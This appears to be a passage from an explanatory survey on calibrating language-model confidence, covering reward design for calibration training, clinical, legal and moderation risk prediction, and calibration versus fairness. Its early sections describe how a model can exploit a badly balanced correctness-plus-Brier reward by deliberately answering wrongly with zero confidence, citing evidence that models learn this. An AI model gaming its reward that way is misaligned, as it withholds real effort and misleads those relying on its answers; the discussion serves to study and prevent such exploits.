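The expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, which makes the last term zero. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6, 0.27 if it states 0.9, and 0.20 if it states 1. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

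Both parts of the reward are necessary. The table compares an honest attempt at a question with a deliberately wrong answer.

| Reward | Answer with a 60% chance, stated as 0.6 | Deliberately wrong answer, stated as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Right or wrong, with Brier penalty | 0.36 | 0 |
| Right or wrong, with log loss | −0.07 | 0 |

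With only the Brier penalty, the model would score best by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Log loss penalizes uncertainty more heavily, so it has the same problem even when a right answer also earns 1. In that case, the model's best answer, stated with calibrated confidence, scores higher on average than a certainly wrong one only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

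The Brier penalty also has to be balanced carefully against the reward for a right answer. If a right answer earned 0.5 instead of 1, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right was below 50%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows experimentally that models can learn to exploit combined rewards in this way, and works out conditions that prevent it.

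Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets, including some on general knowledge, mathematics and science.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
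|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets it halved the error to an ECE of 0.21, which is still high. Much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from matching the model's average confidence to its accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with the 0.235 it would have received for stating 62% confidence, its accuracy, on every question.

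The paper's summary states that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table shows this only for the other datasets. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The base model already stated about 93% on average, and training raised this to about 100%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by much more than confidence did, so the gap between them shrank. On the other datasets accuracy hardly changed, so it widened. (That the base model does so badly here doesn't contradict the evidence that base models are calibrated, which concerned the probabilities of their answers and not the confidence they state.)

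When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward. A separate classifier also reached 0.10 and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67, but it requires a second large model. Starting RLCR from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis also raised its AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 51% to 44%.

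Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the written discussion of uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the discussion still had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

Calibrated confidence can also improve the answers. When the RLCR model answers a question several times, weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence gives a more accurate result than a simple majority vote. But on unfamiliar datasets, the model still assigned high confidence to contradictory answers, so its confidences in the different answers to one question added up to more than 100%.

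Several papers from 2026 address weaknesses of this approach. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods of this kind improved the calibration of Qwen3-8B but lowered its accuracy, so the small drop in accuracy that Damani and colleagues measured may not be typical. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a limit of the training method. The model generates a group of responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every response in the group states a confidence of 95% or more, there is no response stating 40% to reward, so the model can't learn from that group that 40% would have been better.

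*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* obtains confidence from the model through a differentiable function instead of a generated number, so training can adjust it directly without having to sample the right number first. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps verbalised confidence and the Brier score but also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning before the final answer.

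## Why exact probabilities matter in sensitive predictions

People often have to act on a probability well below one half. A doctor may order a scan for a patient with a 10% chance of a tumour, because missing a tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Her decision depends on the probability itself, so a model has to estimate it accurately as well as rank patients correctly by risk.

### The cost of acting and of not acting

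Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. A needless test costs C_FP (a false positive), a missed case costs C_FN (a false negative), and a right decision costs nothing. Testing then costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and not testing costs p × C_FN. Testing is the cheaper choice if p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case does 20 units of harm and a needless test does 1, the threshold for testing is a risk of 1/21, or about 0.048. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.03 for a group of patients, 8% of whom have the disease. The predicted risk is below the threshold, so a doctor who follows the model does not test them, and the expected harm is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 units per patient. If the doctor had tested them all, it would have been 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 units.

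The table adds two more groups of the same size.

| True frequency | Stated risk | Cost without test | Cost with test | Decision from stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.99 | No test (right) |
| 8% | 3% | 1.60 | 0.92 | No test (wrong) |
| 30% | 15% | 6.00 | 0.70 | Test (right) |

The model causes the loss even though it ranks the three groups perfectly. Its largest error, 15 percentage points in the last group, does no harm because the predicted and actual probabilities are both above the threshold. Correcting that error would lower the ECE from 6.9 points to 1.9 without reducing the loss. Correcting the middle group would lower the ECE only to 5.2 but would reduce the loss by 0.68 for each patient in that group. So a low ECE does not guarantee good decisions if the remaining errors are near the threshold.

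(ECE here compares the stated probability of an outcome with how often the outcome occurs. A stated risk of 0.03 is the same as a confidence of 0.97 in the answer "healthy".)

The rule also works in reverse, since a person's threshold shows how they weigh the two kinds of error. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A man with a different threshold can use the same calibrated probability.

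Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a real case in which ranking was a poor guide to usefulness. Researchers tested two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke on 2 million British patients. The AUROC was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but only QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

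### Predicting facts that the input does not determine

Most tests of language models use questions with one right answer. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) instead uses US census records, where the uncertainty is largely aleatoric because people with identical records can have different outcomes. In its main task, 17 language models predicted whether each of the 160,000 people in the test set earned more than $50,000 a year, based on ten facts such as age, sex and place of birth.

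They obtained the probability in two ways, from the answer letters of a multiple-choice question and by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1. The last two rows of the table show results for conventional statistical models that they trained on 1.5 million other records.

| Model | ECE, letters | AUROC, letters | ECE, stated number | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
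| Mixtral 8x22B, post-trained | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.79 | | |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.00 | 0.90 | | |

When the language models answered by letter, they ranked people well but had large calibration errors. The base version of Llama 3 70B ranked people better than logistic regression did, yet its yes-or-no predictions were right less often (70% against 74%) because 0.5 was the wrong cutoff for its scores.

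Post-trained models were overconfident, as in other studies, and often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Base models were underconfident, with probabilities clustered around 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found good calibration with answer letters. This may be because they got their best results from prompts with solved examples, whereas these prompts had none.

Asking for a number improved the calibration of most post-trained models but slightly worsened how well they ranked cases. On each of the five census tasks, at least one language model was well calibrated, but not the same one each time. Users therefore need some labelled data to find out which model to trust.

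*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) broadened the test to 316 tasks from 31 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. GPT-4o mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24, while Llama 3.1 8B had a median AUROC of 0.71 and a median ECE of 0.17. On many tasks, a model's probabilities were too high or too low across the whole range. The predictions often reflected which features mattered but not how common the outcome was.

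Good results on one outcome are a poor guide to results on another. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between outcomes within the same dataset.

### Clinical prediction

Medical studies find the same error of scale. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared two language models with two conventional models at predicting which students would screen positive for depression. It reports a calibration intercept and slope, which come from fitting the log-odds of the outcome as a straight-line function of the model's predicted log-odds. The ideal intercept is 0 and the ideal slope is 1. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

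The last column converts the intercept into roughly how often the outcome occurs when the model states a risk of 50%.

| Model | AUROC | Intercept | Slope | Frequency at a stated 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.844 | −1.39 | 0.96 | 20% |
| XGBoost | 0.846 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 56% |
| GPT | 0.818 | −0.95 | 0.89 | 28% |
| Gemini | 0.834 | −1.21 | 1.04 | 23% |

The four models rank students about equally well, but a predicted 50% corresponds to very different observed rates across the models. Logistic regression has the worst calibration intercept, so the problem is not limited to language models. The slopes are close to 1, so subtracting a constant from the log-odds would remove most of the error.

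Some predicted probabilities are too inaccurate to use before recalibration. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on one hospital's records to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. The model had an AUROC of 0.737, but its average predicted risk was 21%, while only 6% of patients developed the disease. Recalibration brought the Brier score to 0.054, only slightly better than the roughly 0.056 from predicting 6% for everyone. The recalibrated probabilities can be taken at face value, but they don't distinguish much between patients.

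In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, the best cutoffs for the language models were between 0.74 and 0.88. At the customary 0.5 they raised too many false alarms. (One of the prompts gave examples only of patients who had died, which may have pushed its predictions up.)

Training on real outcomes can improve both calibration and ranking. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, split hospital records at a random moment and had a language model write questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. They found the answers in the later notes in a separate step, then trained an adapter for the open model gpt-oss-120b using log loss. Because each question is fixed in advance, the model cannot reduce its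 loss by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong, which is possible under some rewards that combine correctness and confidence.

| Model, on 500 new questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.127 | 0.199 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.040 | 0.145 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5, no special training | 0.042 | 0.146 | 0.80 |
| Always stating 24.8% | | 0.200 | |

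Before training, the model's Brier score was no better than that of assigning every event the same probability, even though the model ranked events well above chance. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean much with 500 questions. The three researchers work for the company whose training software they used.

In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that most studies of clinical language models focus on ranking and give little attention to calibration. Their method adds two terms to the training loss. One penalises confident errors, and the other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the frequency of the outcome among patients with similar notes. For death within 30 days, the method lowered the Brier score of the medical language model BioGPT from 0.064 to 0.038, while the AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.890.

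Some of the error that CURA repairs may come from the ordinary training, which gave extra weight to one class of outcome. Developers usually do this so that a model does not ignore rare events, but it distorts the probabilities. If each death counts 20 times as much as each survival, the prediction with the lowest expected loss for a patient with a true risk of 2% is

20 × 0.02 / (20 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 0.29

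*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.5 with two intensive care specialists, using the records of 201 patients with a brain haemorrhage, 60 of whom later developed a dangerous loss of blood flow. Across three stages of the illness, the model's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75 and the specialists' was 0.71 to 0.76. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.21 for predicting the overall frequency for every patient.

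GPT-5.5 also gave a confidence for each risk estimate. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong, which Ay and colleagues take as a sign that the confidence is unreliable. But a well-calibrated model would have about that error rate if most of those confidences were near 75%. Confidence in a risk estimate is also hard to interpret, because an estimate of 30% is not wrong just because the patient has the predicted outcome.

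### Court judgments and content moderation

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to read the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and state the probability that the court had found a violation. Claude had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.16, while GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.21. A simple method based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.84.

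The calibration errors depend on how Saka chose the cases. Half of the 200 cases ended in a violation, compared with 89.8% of the full test set of 1,000. The odds of a violation are 8.8 times as high in the full set, so a probability of 0.5 that is right for the balanced sample should be 0.9 for the full set. If the models' probabilities reflected how often the court finds a violation, they may have been better suited to real cases than to this sample.

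Saka also scored each paragraph separately and combined the scores with a formula that assumed the 89.8% rate. On the balanced sample, this raised the ECE of both models to about 0.46, whereas a plain average of the same scores kept it at 0.16 or below. Saka attributes the increase to the mismatch between the assumed rate and the sample. The formula also treated the 20 or so paragraphs of a case as independent evidence, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 even without a mismatched rate.

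In content moderation, removing a harmless comment and leaving up a toxic one have different consequences. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments and compared its probabilities with the share of human raters who had called each comment toxic. The AUROC was 0.79 and the ECE 0.25. In a sample of ordinary traffic, when the model gave a probability of 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. Yadav also tested 14 leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.91 and ECEs of 0.05 to 0.19. That test used only 56 comments, so the differences between these models are unreliable.

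Yadav set a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment and 1 for removing a harmless one, so the system should remove a comment when its probability of being toxic is above 1/6, or about 0.167. The system could also pass doubtful comments to a person. Passing on those with a raw probability near 0.5 reduced the total penalty. This doesn't show that the raw probability measures the risk of a serious mistake, because a raw 0.5 corresponded to only 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, which happens to be close to the threshold. After recalibration, passing on comments near 0.5 was slightly worse than choosing comments at random, while passing on those near 0.167 worked as well as using a raw 0.5 had.

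*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each and equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Among the five models in its main ranking, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.127 for OLMo 2 7B, the best calibrated, to 0.368 for Llama 3.1 8B. But with a cutoff of 0.5, OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, while Llama missed 8% and flagged 85% of the harmless ones. At that cutoff, OLMo would be a poor choice for a platform that mainly wants to catch harmful content.

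A single temperature for each model reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The decisions stayed the same only because the cutoff was 0.5. If a model gives an item a 0.10 probability of being harmful, a temperature of 2 raises it to 0.25. At Yadav's threshold of 0.167, the item would be flagged after scaling but not before.

### Confidence in single claims

A decision may depend on one sentence in a long answer. If a response makes four claims and three are right, a confidence of 0.75 in the whole response doesn't help a reader decide which claim to check. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each response into short claims and gave each claim a confidence score based on how often it recurred in other samples, a model's check of the claim, or both. They then recalibrated the scores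 so that a user could accept claims above a threshold and look up the rest.

The results are mixed. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the method had a lower ECE than temperature scaling of the whole answer (0.006 against 0.096), but it was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.62 against 0.77) and had a worse Brier score (0.208 against 0.165). For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the ECE was higher than with no correction, although the paper's text reports that it fell for every model.

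The method did worst on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.41 with the method and 0.12 with temperature scaling. A model that has learned a misconception repeats it in most samples and rates it as correct when asked, so both sources of confidence are high. Having a second model cross-examine the first reduced the ECE to 0.11. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions need outside evidence or active checking.

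### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within every group. Suppose it predicts a 0.3 risk of disease for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them have the disease. If 40 of the cases are among the 100 women and 20 are among the 100 men, the model should have predicted 0.4 for women and 0.2 for men. With a treatment threshold of 0.25, all the men would be treated when they should not be, while a threshold of 0.35 would leave all the women untreated when they should be treated.

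Cruz and colleagues found errors of this kind in the census data. On average, the post-trained Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people income scores 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. For Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13. Most other models had smaller gaps, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

Calibrating each large group separately is not always enough. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The bank's predictions are calibrated for that community, but it refuses the reliable borrowers there along with the rest.

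Multicalibration is a stricter form of calibration that also improves ranking. It requires predictions to be calibrated within each of a set of groups, which can be very numerous, such as every group defined by a combination of four facts. Among the members of a group who are assigned probability v, about a share v must have the outcome. A bank's repayment predictions fail this requirement if one of the groups is "people in this community with steady jobs" and those people repay more often than predicted.

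A simple procedure achieves this by repeatedly finding a group and a stated probability for which the average error is too large, then shifting those predictions by the error. If the error is δ and the affected people make up a share s of the population, each shift lowers the Brier score by s × δ². In the example with 200 patients, correcting the women's risk lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, and correcting the men's lowers it by the same amount. The predictions become more accurate with each shift, and the procedure must end because the Brier score cannot fall below zero. The procedure does not correct biased records, and with a limited sample it works only for groups large enough to measure.

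### The conflict with equal error rates

One idea of fairness is that probabilities should be calibrated within each group. Another is that errors should be equally common in each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes a dispute in the United States involving both ideas. It concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Critics showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its probabilities were equally well calibrated for both groups.

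Both can be true at once. The table shows a tool that gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1, and is perfectly calibrated in each of two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 40 | 20 |
| Score 0.6 | 60 people, 36 with the outcome | 20 people, 12 with the outcome |
| Score 0.1 | 40 people, 4 with the outcome | 80 people, 8 with the outcome |
| False alarms, if 0.6 counts as high-risk | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
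| Missed cases | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a better tool cannot avoid this. They ask for calibration within each group and for two kinds of balance. People who have the outcome should receive the same average score x in both groups, and people who don't have it should receive the same average score y. Let r be the share of a group that has the outcome. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to r, so

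r·x + (1 − r)·y = r

which rearranges to

r / (1 − r) = y / (1 − x)

The right side is the same for both groups, so r must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0, which makes the right side undefined. They also show that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example in which a forecast gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that the forecast gave her two sunny days a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

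This is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of a faulty forecast, but it is a weaker answer to a defendant who stays in jail because his group's rate is high, when he would not have been arrested again. If each type of error does the same harm to everyone, using a calibrated score with one threshold minimises the total harm, but it doesn't settle who should bear the errors. Equalising the error rates in the table would mean treating people with the same risk differently or discarding some of the information in the scores.

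### When the order is enough

If a clinic has 50 places in a programme and 1,000 eligible patients, it can admit the 50 with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. Turtel and colleagues measured how common the predicted events were among the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk. Before training, the model's probabilities were no better than a constant prediction by Brier score, but events were still 2.3 times as common in that top tenth as overall, so the model was already useful for filling a fixed number of places. After training, events were 3.1 times as common in the top tenth as overall.

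Miscalibration can still matter if it differs between groups. If a model overstates risk at one hospital and understates it at another, patients from the first will get too many places on a shared list, even if the model ranks the patients within each hospital perfectly. The clinic also needs probabilities to decide whether 50 places are enough, or whether the fiftieth patient will benefit.

Recalibration also cannot make up for poor ranking. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) considers tools that flag defendants likely to be arrested for violence before trial, which happens in about 2% to 5% of cases. A flag's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the flag is among people who are arrested for violence than among those who aren't. For most flags to be right, this ratio must exceed 19 if 5% of defendants are arrested for violence, and 49 if 2% are. The ratios reported for COMPAS are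 too low. After recalibration, the tool's probabilities would correctly reflect that most flagged people will not be arrested for violence, but the tool would be no better at choosing whom to flag.

### What people do with a probability

An accurate probability helps only if someone uses it well. In the earlier example, a doctor who reads an 8% risk as "unlikely" and skips the test has the same expected loss, 1.6, as a doctor who was told the risk was 3%. A doctor who tests every patient also gains nothing from the number.

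Saka cites two studies on how people use prediction sets, which list several possible answers instead of giving a probability. Hullman and colleagues warn that showing such sets to reviewers doesn't automatically improve their decisions, while Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with sets whose size varied with the uncertainty than with fixed-size sets. The clinical studies by Turtel, Ay and their colleagues compared probabilities with past records, so they cannot show whether better calibration would have changed anyone's treatment.

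Patients also use predicted probabilities to make their own decisions. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering fertility treatment. A model that overstates the chance of a birth gives them false hope and may lead them into a stressful treatment, even if its AUROC is high. No fixed threshold applies, because each couple weighs the chance of a birth against the burden of treatment.

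People often think about risk in ranges too broad for applying a threshold. Ay and colleagues had the two specialists choose among four ranges of risk, the lowest being 0 to 25%. A threshold of 4.8% falls inside that range, so a doctor who thinks in such ranges could not apply it. Software could compare the probability with the threshold and show the doctor only a recommendation to test, but a doctor who didn't see the probability would be less likely to notice if it was wrong.
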